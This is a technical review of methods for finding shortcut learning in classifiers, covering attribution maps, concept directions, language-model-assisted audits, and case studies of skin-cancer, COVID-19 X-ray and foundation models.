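Sometimes people can name an attribute that a model might be using but not the visible cue that reveals it. For example, a chest X-ray classifier may depend on the patient's sex without anyone knowing which part of the image it uses. The cue may also differ between patients, and averaging heatmaps over the whole dataset would then blur the different cues together.

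Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, address this by comparing three networks. One is the network under audit. Another learns the same task from data in which the suspected attribute and the label are roughly unrelated, so it has little reason to use the attribute. The last learns to predict the attribute itself. For each image, the method divides the picture into a grid and ranks the cells by their attribution in each network. Call the three lists of ranks $u$ (audited), $w$ (balanced) and $v$ (attribute). The method removes from $u$ and $v$ whatever a linear fit on $w$ can explain, then correlates the remainders:

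$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}} = \operatorname{corr}\big(u - \hat{u}(w),\; v - \hat{v}(w)\big).$$

A high value means the audited network emphasises the same places as the attribute network, beyond what the task accounts for. The cells' contributions to this correlation form a shortcut map for the image. Swapping the roles of $v$ and $w$ gives a map of the evidence for the intended task. Non-negative matrix factorisation then describes each image's maps as a blend of a few recurring patterns, eight in most of the experiments, so one image can show several shortcuts.

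On chest X-rays with sex as the suspected attribute, the shortcut patterns clustered around the breast shadow or in lower areas outside the lungs. When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, the ten images that best matched one pattern included nine men and eight blond people, and the network got nine of the ten wrong. The patterns also help to choose images for inspection. When Achara and colleagues used them to pick the riskiest 20% of new images, that 20% contained well over 20% of the errors on every dataset.

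The maps are a less reliable guide to what the network uses. A cell can light up because both networks ranked it unexpectedly low, not only because both ranked it high. Achara and colleagues also masked the cells with the strongest shortcut evidence, which should have helped the groups that the shortcut harms, but the results were mixed. In bird photographs, where the shortcut was the background, masking those cells widened the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups by 1 to 7 points. Masking the task cells, as expected, widened it far more, by 38 to 59 points.

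### Inspecting single neurons

Another approach is to look at the parts of the network instead of its decisions. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, did this for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used a network trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input, because the neurons in such networks often respond to things that people can recognise. Its last layer before the output has 2,048 neurons, too many to check for every class. They therefore scored the importance of neuron $j$ for class $i$ as

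$$\text{importance}_{ij} = \bar{r}_j(i) \times w_{ij},$$

where $\bar{r}_j(i)$ is the neuron's average activation on images that the network assigns to the class, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight connecting the neuron to the class's score. They kept the top five neurons for each class.

An earlier method chose neurons by how well they predicted the network's mistakes. Singla and Feizi objected that this misses shortcuts that consistently lead to the right answer.

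Five online workers judged each neuron by looking at the five photographs that activated it most, the matching heatmaps, and copies of the photographs altered to activate it even more. The altered copies help when a heatmap is ambiguous. In one case the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the alteration made the wires stand out, showing that the neuron was responding to them. The workers chose whether the neuron's feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them chose a separate object or the background, the feature counted as spurious.

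The study covered 232 classes and 1,160 neuron-class pairs. The workers judged 160 of these pairs spurious, including one whose neuron responded to fingers in pictures of "band aid". They found at least one spurious feature in 93 classes, or 40% of those studied. This share may not hold for ImageNet as a whole, because Singla and Feizi deliberately included classes with unusually high and unusually low accuracy.

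Extending each judgement to more images saves the most labour. Singla and Feizi took the class's 65 images that most activated the neuron and assumed they all showed the same feature. A second study with workers supported this assumption 95% of the time. The resulting masks let them test ordinary networks by adding noise to particular regions, which matters because the neurons came from an unusual network. For the class "drake", noise on any of the spurious regions cut a standard network's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any of the duck's own features cut it by less than 5%.

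The method examines only five neurons per class, and Singla and Feizi warn that it may miss features with no clear location, such as gender. A single neuron can also be a poor unit to search because, as Pahde and colleagues point out, several neurons may respond to the same concept and one neuron may respond to several unrelated ones. One remedy is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features, each meant to represent one concept a person can understand. Another is to look for combinations of neurons.

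### Concept directions

A *concept direction*, or concept activation vector, is a combination of neurons that tracks a concept such as "tag present". To fit one, researchers record the activations $a(x)$ at one layer for images with and without the tag, then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's weights form a vector $v$ that points from "no tag" towards "tag".

A method from 2018 called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) uses this vector to measure how sensitive the model is to the concept:

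$$S(x) = \nabla_{a} f\big(a(x)\big) \cdot v.$$

This is the rate at which the score for "sick" changes as the activations move towards "tag". The TCAV score for a class is the share of its images for which $S(x)$ is positive. In the earlier two-feature model, where the score is 3 × tag + 1 × lesion, the sensitivity $S(x)$ is 3 for the tag and 1 for the lesion. Both concepts get a TCAV score of 100%, because the TCAV score depends only on how often the sensitivity is positive and ignores its size. Since $S(x)$ is a gradient, it falls to zero if the model's score has levelled off.

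A bigger problem is that the vector that best separates two sets of activations may not be the direction in which the tag moves them. Suppose one neuron outputs tag + brightness and another outputs brightness alone. A classifier can detect the tag perfectly by subtracting the second output from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But adding a tag to an X-ray raises the first neuron by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the tag moves the activations in the direction (1, 0). If the network's score is the sum of the two neurons, the tag raises the score by 1. The sensitivity along the classifier's direction is 1 − 1 = 0, which would wrongly suggest that the tag has no effect on the score.

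Pahde and colleagues therefore use a newer version, from 2025, called a Pattern-CAV. It replaces the classifier with a covariance:

$$v = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[a, q]}{\operatorname{var}[q]},$$

where $q$ is 1 for images with the tag and 0 for the rest. For a yes-or-no label, this equals the average activation with the tag minus the average without it. In the example, brightness is unrelated to the tag and averages out, so the formula gives (1, 0). This is why the covariance version resists noise better. The classifier gives weight to any neuron that helps it cancel the noise, whereas the covariance ignores neurons that don't vary with the tag.

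Either version can go wrong if the images come from different classes. In the X-rays from the two hospitals, 98% of tagged images and 2% of untagged images show sick patients. If every sick patient has a lesion and no healthy patient does, the averages for tagged and untagged images differ by 1 for the tag and 0.96 for the lesion. The direction meant to represent the tag would then point almost equally towards disease. Delzer and Bender therefore fit the direction within one class. In the X-ray example, that leaves only 10 untagged sick patients to average over.

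Someone has to label a concept before its direction can be fitted, so a concept direction can extend a search but can't start one. Pahde and colleagues fit a direction to a few suspicious images, perhaps from a SpRAy cluster. They then score every image in the dataset by $v \cdot a(x)$ and inspect those with the highest scores. After correcting any wrong labels, they fit the direction again and repeat. Other methods find directions without labels by breaking the activations down into recurring components. A person must still work out what each component represents, and there is no guarantee that any will match the tag.

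### Letting language models name the candidates

Someone still has to work out what the examples have in common for each cluster, neuron or unlabelled direction. Two projects from 2026 use language models for much of this work.

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) applies the idea to sound. Its pipeline cuts each recording into 100-millisecond pieces, silences random pieces and records how the classifier's output changes. It uses these changes to estimate which pieces matter most, then silences all but the top 10%. Six audio-language models, which take sound as input and produce text, describe what remains. A text model reads the descriptions of 30 clips per class and lists five concepts that recur in that class but not in the others. The pipeline keeps a concept if at least three of the six audio-language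 models support it.

To test this, they trained classifiers on clips where one sound usually came with another, such as applause with laughter. They counted a shortcut as learned if the classifier did significantly worse on clips without the accompanying sound. Four of the five pairs met this standard:

| Target sound | Accompanying sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | Concepts the pipeline reported |
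|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter, Applause |
| Bird | Wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | Bird Chirping, Continuous Sound |
| Car | Male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male Speech, Car Engine |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking, Water Splashing |
| Dog | Clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | Dog Barking, Sneezing, Grunting, Whimpering |

Recall here is the average of the share of target clips that the classifier recognises and the share of other clips that it correctly rejects. The pipeline named three of the four learned shortcuts precisely. It described the fourth, wind, only as "Continuous Sound", but someone could recognise it by playing the clips. The pipeline gave no false alarms about the planted sounds. It didn't report a clock for the dog classifier, which hadn't learned that shortcut, or any of the planted sounds for classifiers trained on clips without them.

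Other odd concepts turned up. The audio models misidentified dense applause as an explosion and a small dog's high-pitched cries as sneezing. "Crowd Noise" also appeared for applause, and 21 of the 30 applause clips had crowd-related labels. That might be another shortcut, but Bolaños and colleagues didn't test whether the classifier depended on it. Developers would need to check each of the pipeline's suggestions another way.

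*UNMASK* builds such a check into its search for shortcuts in text. Its main test used pairs of sentences, where the classifier must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It must write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, so a computer can look for it in the whole dataset.

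The model proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. The pipeline then kept patterns that were associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, and selected the ten best. These included several measures of how many words the two sentences share, which are associated with "follows", and several kinds of negation, which are associated with "contradicts". Researchers had already found both biases by hand, so the search did find real ones.

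To find out which patterns the classifier uses, *UNMASK* first applies the screening test described earlier. A language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the relationship between the sentences. Code confirms the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks that the right answer hasn't changed. If the classifier's confidence in the associated label falls reliably, the classifier counts as using the pattern. By this test, BERT, a widely used language network, relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a similar network with stronger training, relied on six. Removing the overlap of more than two words lowered the predicted probability of "follows" by 15 points on average.

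The pattern with the strongest association, "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, failed the test for both networks. *UNMASK* presents this as evidence that a network need not rely on a strongly correlated pattern. But removing the pattern still lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing ordinary negation did. The pattern appears in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples for a clear result.

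The rewriting is also imperfect, as 94 of 100 rewritten examples checked kept the right answer. When an example contains several patterns, the language model removes them together, so one pattern's effect can be mistaken for another's.

*UNMASK* also can't determine whether a pattern is spurious. On film reviews, it found that words such as "awesome" and "stupid" were associated with the label, but none of the 13 patterns it could test passed the rewriting check. That is reassuring, because such words express the opinion that the classifier should detect. On online comments, where the task was to recognise toxic ones, all ten patterns passed. Six involved mentions of religion, race or sexual orientation, which are plausible shortcuts. But the pattern with the largest effect was the presence of insults such as "idiot", which a classifier for toxic comments probably should use.

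*UNMASK* writes every pattern as a true-or-false test in a line of code, which makes the pattern easy to check but limits the search. It can find a negation or an unusually long sentence, but not a shortcut based on topic or writing style that such a test can't express.

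## Which shortcuts have explanations exposed in real classifiers?

Researchers planted many of the shortcuts described so far to test whether a search would find them. Others turned up in classifiers built for other purposes. Such a shortcut may already be harming patients if the classifier is in a product on sale, but in a benchmark model it mostly shows what could go wrong elsewhere.

### Skin cancer classifiers on sale

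DeGrave and colleagues audited five skin cancer classifiers in 2023. Two were consumer phone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The other three came from research: DeepDerm, which reproduced a famous academic classifier; ModelDerm 2018, a later version of which received approval for sale in Europe; and a model that imitated the winner of a 2020 competition. None of the five performed satisfactorily on the only collection of photographs certain not to overlap with their training data.

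The two dermatologists who compared the "benign" and "malignant" counterfactuals found that many of the differences were medically sound. For all five classifiers, the difference they noted most often was a darker lesion, which usually pushed the prediction towards melanoma, as it would for a doctor. The one exception was ModelDerm on magnified close-ups taken with a dermatoscope, a type of image it had never trained on. DeepDerm and both apps also responded to irregular pigment networks. More colours in a lesion generally counted towards malignancy, and the competition-style model responded most to a blue-white veil, a known sign of melanoma.

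The doubtful features were mostly in the skin around the lesion or in the picture as a whole:

| Feature | Effect on the prediction | Possible medical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Benign or malignant, depending on the classifier | Age or sun exposure, which is a risk factor |
| Hair | Usually benign in close-ups, sometimes malignant in ordinary photographs | Where on the body the lesion is |
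| Grooves in the skin | Benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | Location, age or sun exposure |
| Tint and lighting | Benign or malignant, depending on the classifier | Almost certainly none |

DeGrave and colleagues found no dermatological literature establishing that doctors commonly use any of these features as a sign, but only the one in the last row is clearly a shortcut. The others may carry some real information about the patient, even if few dermatologists would want a diagnosis to depend on them. In one case, Scanoma mistook a benign lesion for melanoma partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves.

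An earlier study found that such classifiers are less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The counterfactuals suggested a reason, although nobody had sorted the images by skin tone. The malignant versions often had darker surrounding skin, especially for the competition-style model, which had trained only on images of light skin. This would be a problem whether the cause was skin tone or lighting, because manufacturers often design cameras to reproduce light skin better than dark skin.

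DeGrave and colleagues found problems in these classifiers but did not fix them. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), study co-author Roxana Daneshjou said that finding such problems "would give developers the chance to correct the problem". The article does not mention any developer that had done so.

A much simpler test exposed a shortcut in another skin cancer system, one with European approval. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes how researchers compared the system's outputs before and after the patient's skin was marked with violet surgical ink, and found that the system relied partly on the ink. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reports a 40% increase in false positives in what is probably the same case. This test needed no explanation method,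 but someone had to suspect the ink first. Probably no one would test for skin grooves without having seen the counterfactuals.

### X-ray models built for hospitals

In 2020, several research groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 very accurately in chest X-rays. Many had taken their COVID-19 cases from a public collection of images from journal articles and websites, and their other cases from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly.

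DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and tested them on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. They also trained networks on the Spanish images and tested them on the first dataset. They measured performance by *AUC*, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

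Both sets of networks had an average AUC above 0.99 on new images from their own dataset. On the other dataset, the averages were 0.70 and 0.76, according to DeGrave, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Nine other network designs, some tailored to COVID-19, showed a similar gap.

That test showed that the networks were unreliable, but not why. Journals may print X-rays with unusually obvious disease, which would make the Spanish cases harder by comparison. To check this, the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on the film, and the gap remained.

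Heatmaps gave more specific evidence. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the letters that technicians place on a film to mark left and right, which had a different style in each source. They also highlighted the edges of the picture, the patient's shoulders, and arrows added to the images from journals.

The researchers also trained a generative model to make X-rays from patients without COVID-19 resemble those from patients with it, and the reverse. The model changed lung opacity, a real sign of the disease, as well as the letters and the image borders. Unlike the generators in the skin cancer audit, it learned only from the images, not from a classifier, so its changes show what a classifier could use. The classifiers did reliably assign the altered images to the opposite class.

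The most direct evidence came from editing the X-rays. The researchers swapped the letters between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the patient without the disease and fell by a factor of almost 280 for the patient with it. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds as much, and only four raised them as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

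The case also shows how a model can do fairly well at a new hospital by relying on shortcuts. In both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, so a COVID-19 model that relied on either could keep some of its accuracy in the new setting. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease. This is partly an inference, because they did not measure how much of the models' remaining performance at the new hospital depended on such shortcuts.

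They recommended collecting images that match the patients a system will serve, and predicting the severity of visible disease instead of a yes-or-no diagnosis. Later work supports the emphasis on data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that respond only to an image's sharpness or only to its contrast. These networks could separate the two classes in COVIDx, an early open dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review that found a lack of clinically viable X-ray and scan models a year into the pandemic, and names shortcuts as a major reason.

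Two older studies had uncovered similar problems mainly by choosing their test data carefully. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia model on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.93 on new images from those systems but 0.82 at a third. About a third of the X-rays from one of the training systems showed pneumonia, against about 1% from the other, so ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86. When the researchers resampled the training data so that both systems had the same rate of pneumonia, the model did about as well at the third hospital as at the first two. Heatmaps played a smaller part. DeGrave recounts that they helped to show that the left and right markers revealed which hospital an X-ray came from.

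In 2019, Badgeley and colleagues studied a model that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.67 on a test set in which patients with and without fractures were similar in characteristics such as age. When the researchers also balanced details of the hospital's procedures, including the scanner, it fell to 0.52, hardly better than guessing. These drops are stronger evidence than a heatmap could give, because they show how much of the model's success depended on the balanced variables. A heatmap might not have shown the scanner's influence, since a scanner can leave traces across the whole image. However, the researchers could balance only variables that the hospital had recorded.

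Separating patients into groups also exposed a shortcut in models that detect a collapsed lung. According to DeGrave, these models relied on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Anyone who knows how doctors treat a collapsed lung could think of this test, but the COVID-19 networks' use of shoulder position is much harder to guess.

### Foundation models

Many developers now start with a *foundation model*, a network already trained on a very large collection of images to turn any picture into a list of numbers, called the picture's representation. They then train a small classifier on those numbers for each task, rather than a whole network. If the representation emphasises the wrong feature, every classifier built on it can inherit the problem.

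Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such problems without choosing a task in advance. They asked why a foundation model treats two images as similar. The similarity of images $x$ and $x'$ is the sum, over every number $k$ in the representation, of the first image's value times the second's. Their method, BiLRP, uses layer-wise relevance propagation to divide each value among the parts of its image, then multiplies the results:

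$$R_{ij} = \sum_k R_i^{(k)}(x)\, R_j^{(k)}(x').$$

Here $R_{ij}$ is how much part $i$ of the first image and part $j$ of the second together contribute to the similarity. Suppose the representation is a single number, 3 × tag + 1 × lesion, and both X-rays contain both features. Each X-ray's representation is then 4, so the similarity is 4 × 4 = 16. Of this, 9 comes from the two tags, 1 from the two lesions, and 6 from pairing a tag with a lesion. The model treats the patients as similar mostly because both have a tag.

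Using BiLRP, Kauffmann and colleagues found a similar problem in PubMedCLIP, a foundation model adapted to medical images. The model represented two X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because both had text on them. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It classified every image from the American hospital correctly, but gave false alarms for 10 of the 25 images of patients without COVID-19 in the public collection. With so few images, the exact false-alarm rate is uncertain. Comparing accuracy by source also revealed the problem, but that required a trained classifier and a record of where each image came from, while BiLRP required neither.

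The researchers then examined general-purpose models. In CLIP, a foundation model from OpenAI, a logo in the corner contributed to the similarity of two photographs of garbage trucks. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the trucks themselves. In photographs of fish, all three responded to the people in the picture. To measure the effect, the researchers trained classifiers to distinguish 8 types of truck and 16 types of fish. They then added the logo to every truck picture, and kept only the fish pictures that included people, rebalancing the classes:

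| Model | Trucks | Trucks, all with logo | Fish | Fish, only with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP after repair | 85.2% | 85.0% | not tested | not tested |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Ordinary supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo result is convincing because only the logo changed, and only CLIP did much worse. The fish result is harder to interpret because pictures with people in them may be more difficult to classify. The ordinary supervised network also lost 2 points on them. CLIP lost only slightly more, at 2.7 points, but Barlow Twins lost 7.5.

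Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to how each model was trained. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle often makes that easy. CLIP learns to match photographs with captions, and visible text and faces help it do so. If so, collecting more photographs might not remove the problem.

This shortcut is one of the few with a tested repair. The researchers removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, which restored accuracy on trucks with logos to 85.0%. They argue for correcting the foundation model because otherwise every developer who uses it has to find and fix the same shortcut. However, a developer whose task is to read signs would presumably still need the text features.

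Correctly detecting a feature in a representation shows that a classifier could use it, not that it does. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 automatic tests to the representations that seven networks produced for 2,000 chest X-rays. Between 6 and 8 of the tests flagged the patient's sex as a possible shortcut. But three of the 13 always flagged a shortcut on artificial data that contained none. Of the other 10, only 3 to 5 flagged sex.

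### Benchmark models

The best-known case is probably the horse classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined in 2019, which relied on a copyright tag in the images. It was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image model, built only to do well on PASCAL VOC, a public test collection from 2007. The tag had gone unnoticed among the collection's 9,963 images, which few people would ever look through in full.

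The explanation was important here because ordinary testing could not have exposed the tag. Accuracy might have dropped on photographs from elsewhere, but a developer could have blamed unfamiliar horses or backgrounds. The heatmap showed the researchers which corner to edit, and SpRAy showed them the padding in the aeroplane pictures. They diagnosed both problems but did not repair the models.

Kauffmann and colleagues found a less visible shortcut in a factory-inspection benchmark, where models see only faultless products during training and must then flag defective ones. One simple model compares each new picture with the faultless ones pixel by pixel and flags it if it is too different. Its F1 score averaged 0.92 out of 1 on five types of product. This score combines the share of defects the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

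The defect classifier's heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, but part of each score came from the plain background. The researchers then broke the scores down by fineness of detail as well as by position, and found that the background's contribution came mainly from very fine detail, which has little to do with scratches or cracks. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such detail, the F1 score fell to 0.80 and the share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. A factory could cause the same failure by improving its image software.

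Blurring every image before it reached the model restored most of the lost performance, with an F1 score of 0.94 under the old shrinking method and 0.93 under the new one. PatchCore, a more sophisticated model, had dropped from 0.92 with the old method to 0.85 with the new one, and blurring raised these scores to 0.97 and 0.96. A developer who happened to change the software could have found the weakness without a heatmap, but would have had little reason to try blurring.

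Kauffmann and colleagues describe their study as the first to show Clever Hans effects in models trained without labels. However, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them in at least some cases for every anomaly detection model it covered, and found that combining several models reduced the effect. The journal version of Kauffmann and colleagues' study, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), again reports that such effects are widespread.

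### Auditing the data before there is a model

A developer can also look for likely shortcuts before training a classifier. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed G-AUDIT for this. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported the tool's journal publication in July 2026. G-AUDIT extends the idea behind *Data AUDIT* (2023), which screened medical images, to text and tables.

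Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe the method. For each recorded attribute $A$, such as the hospital or the patient's age, G-AUDIT computes two quantities. *Utility* measures how much the attribute reveals about the label $Y$:

$$\text{utility} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. *Detectability* measures how well a separate network can work out the attribute from the input alone. An attribute is a likely shortcut if both are high, because it would help a classifier and the classifier could find it.

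In the 1,000 X-rays where the tag matches the diagnosis 98% of the time, half the patients are sick, so the initial uncertainty about the diagnosis is 1 bit. Knowing about the tag reduces this to 0.14 bits, so the tag's utility is 0.86. A bright tag in a fixed corner would also be very easy to detect. But a lesion that appears in every sick patient and no healthy one would have a utility of 1. G-AUDIT can't distinguish the tag from the lesion, and Drenkow and colleagues say domain experts still have to make that judgement.

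A network might predict the hospital correctly just by recognising the disease, if most of that hospital's patients have it. When the disease determines what the image looks like, G-AUDIT therefore trains a separate network within each class, so that the diagnosis can't help predict an attribute such as the hospital.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to a public collection of 25,331 skin images:

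| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three have no obvious connection to cancer and are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. Even after the researchers resized all the pictures to the same dimensions, a network could still largely infer the original height.

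To estimate how much harm a seemingly small utility of 0.05 could do, they added an artificial mark with about the same utility to the images, trained a classifier, and tested it on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong answer. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This test is deliberately pessimistic, since the mark was perfectly visible and the pattern would rarely reverse completely in a real clinic.

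In three tasks on recognising stigmatising language in doctors' notes, medical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two. An audit limited to race and sex would have missed specialty. In intensive care records, some of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements, such as an unrecorded temperature.

Drenkow and colleagues say that their procedure would automatically find shortcuts such as watermarks and chest drains, which researchers had found by inspecting images. This seems too optimistic, because the procedure examines only attributes that someone has recorded. Nobody had recorded the copyright tags in the horse pictures, so it could not have audited them. A heatmap can be made without such records, but only once a model has been trained.

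### How common are such shortcuts?

DeGrave wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how widely medical image models depend on spurious correlations. We can't determine this from published cases, because they probably overrepresent models with shortcuts. Finding a surprising watermark makes a better paper than finding nothing wrong with a classifier.

Researchers also choose where to look for shortcuts. The COVID-19 researchers sought out published work whose data sources made shortcuts especially likely. Kauffmann and colleagues studied the five of the factory benchmark's 15 product types on which their simple model scored above 0.9. These are sensible ways to demonstrate a problem, but they provide little evidence of how often it occurs.

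The skin cancer audit is a better guide, since DeGrave and colleagues chose five classifiers to represent the state of the art, and all five responded to doubtful features. But five is a small sample, and the developers of some other prominent systems declined to share their models. Researchers also could not audit many COVID-19 models because they were trained on private data. Selective publication could exaggerate the problem, while restricted access could hide part of it.

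A reassuring heatmap in a developer's own paper is weak evidence that the classifier avoids shortcuts. DeGrave notes that groups who built COVID-19 detectors published only one to three heatmaps each. So few could easily miss a shortcut, and developers may not pick them at random.

The known cases are also mostly things a person can see and name, such as letters, logos, tags and a pink tint. But networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors find very hard, and race from several kinds of medical scan. Researchers have found a few features that help to tell the sexes apart in retinal photographs, but have not established whether the networks use them. For race, researchers checked the likely explanations and found no clear answer.

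## Do people notice an unknown shortcut when they are shown explanations?

Researchers looking for faults found the padding in the aeroplane pictures and the letters on the COVID-19 X-rays. An engineer who must decide whether a hospital can use a finished model is in a weaker position. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues designed an experiment around such an engineer. Her network grades knee arthritis from X-rays but relies on a hospital tag. She hasn't been told about the tag and must judge the network from its explanations alone.

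### Planting a shortcut and confirming it

The researchers used X-rays of hands, which networks sorted into five stages of growth; X-rays of knees, sorted into five grades of arthritis; and photographs of ten dog breeds. As a shortcut, they added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to images of a single class. In one version, for example, the tag appeared on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

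To confirm that a network depended on the shortcut, they computed a *spurious score*. They took images that lacked the shortcut and that the network did not assign to the shortcut's class, added the shortcut, and counted how many the network then moved into that class. For a network $f$, an image $x$, a shortcut $c$ and its class $j$, the score is

$$P\big(f(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big).$$

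The tag-only model in the two-hospital example would score 1, because adding a tag to any X-ray it classifies as healthy changes its prediction to "sick". The lung model would score 0. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the shortcuts, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and every class.

### Did the heatmaps differ?

The researchers used both kinds of network to test whether the explanations revealed the fault. They compared heatmaps using a standard measure of visual similarity. They counted scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Two pictures of random noise score almost 0.

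The *known-signal* measure is how similar the faulty network's heatmap for a tagged image is to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, so a high value is good. The *cause-for-concern* measure is how similar the faulty and clean networks' heatmaps are for an image without the tag. It covers the case of an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and has no tagged images. A high value is bad because the faulty network's heatmap looks normal. The *false-alarm* measure is how similar the two networks' heatmaps are for a tagged image. A high value is also bad here, because the clean network looks faulty. A variant of this measure compares the clean network's heatmap with the ideal tag-only map.

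These are the values for the tag, in the order hands, knees and dogs:

| Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | Clean network against tag-only map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.51 / 0.71 | 0.37 / 0.32 / 0.42 | 0.51 / 0.46 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.42 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.39 / 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.55 / 0.47 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 0.48 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.47 / 0.79 | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.53 / 0.45 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.41 / 0.77 |
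| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation drops negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network.

A bright tag on a heatmap is weak evidence that the network uses the tag. The known-signal values are fairly encouraging, since a faulty network's heatmaps do highlight a tag when there is one, but the values in the last column, for networks that ignore the tag, are nearly as high. For the dogs, the clean network's gradient heatmaps were closer to the tag-only map (0.76) than the faulty network's were (0.71). The engineer would still need to cut the tag out or paste it elsewhere to check whether the network uses it.

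Results for the blurred background were much worse. The known-signal values ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, so even someone who knew about the blur would have had trouble confirming it from a heatmap.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern values that heatmaps do not reveal a tag the user doesn't know about, but this fits poorly with their own scale. For three of the four methods, the values run from 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity or just above it, so the faulty network's heatmaps did look different, even on images without a tag. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.64 to 0.75, clearly fits the conclusion. Adebayo and colleagues also argue that the methods are more prone to false alarms than to true ones, because the false-alarm values are usually higher than the cause-for-concern values. That doesn't follow either, since a low cause-for-concern value is the good outcome.

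Their conclusion should still be taken seriously, because the engineer can't make the comparison. She has only one network, and if she had a clean one for the same task, she would use it instead. Without a clean network, she can't tell that a heatmap is unusual. Two clean networks from separate training runs might also produce rather different heatmaps, in which case a weak similarity would be little evidence about the tag.

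The other two kinds of explanation had the same limitation. TCAV, which tests a network's sensitivity to a concept that the user supplies, detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur when the researchers tested for each. When they tested only legitimate concepts, such as the parts of the hand that a radiologist inspects, the scores of faulty and clean networks did not differ significantly. They also tried a program that proposes image segments as concepts, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

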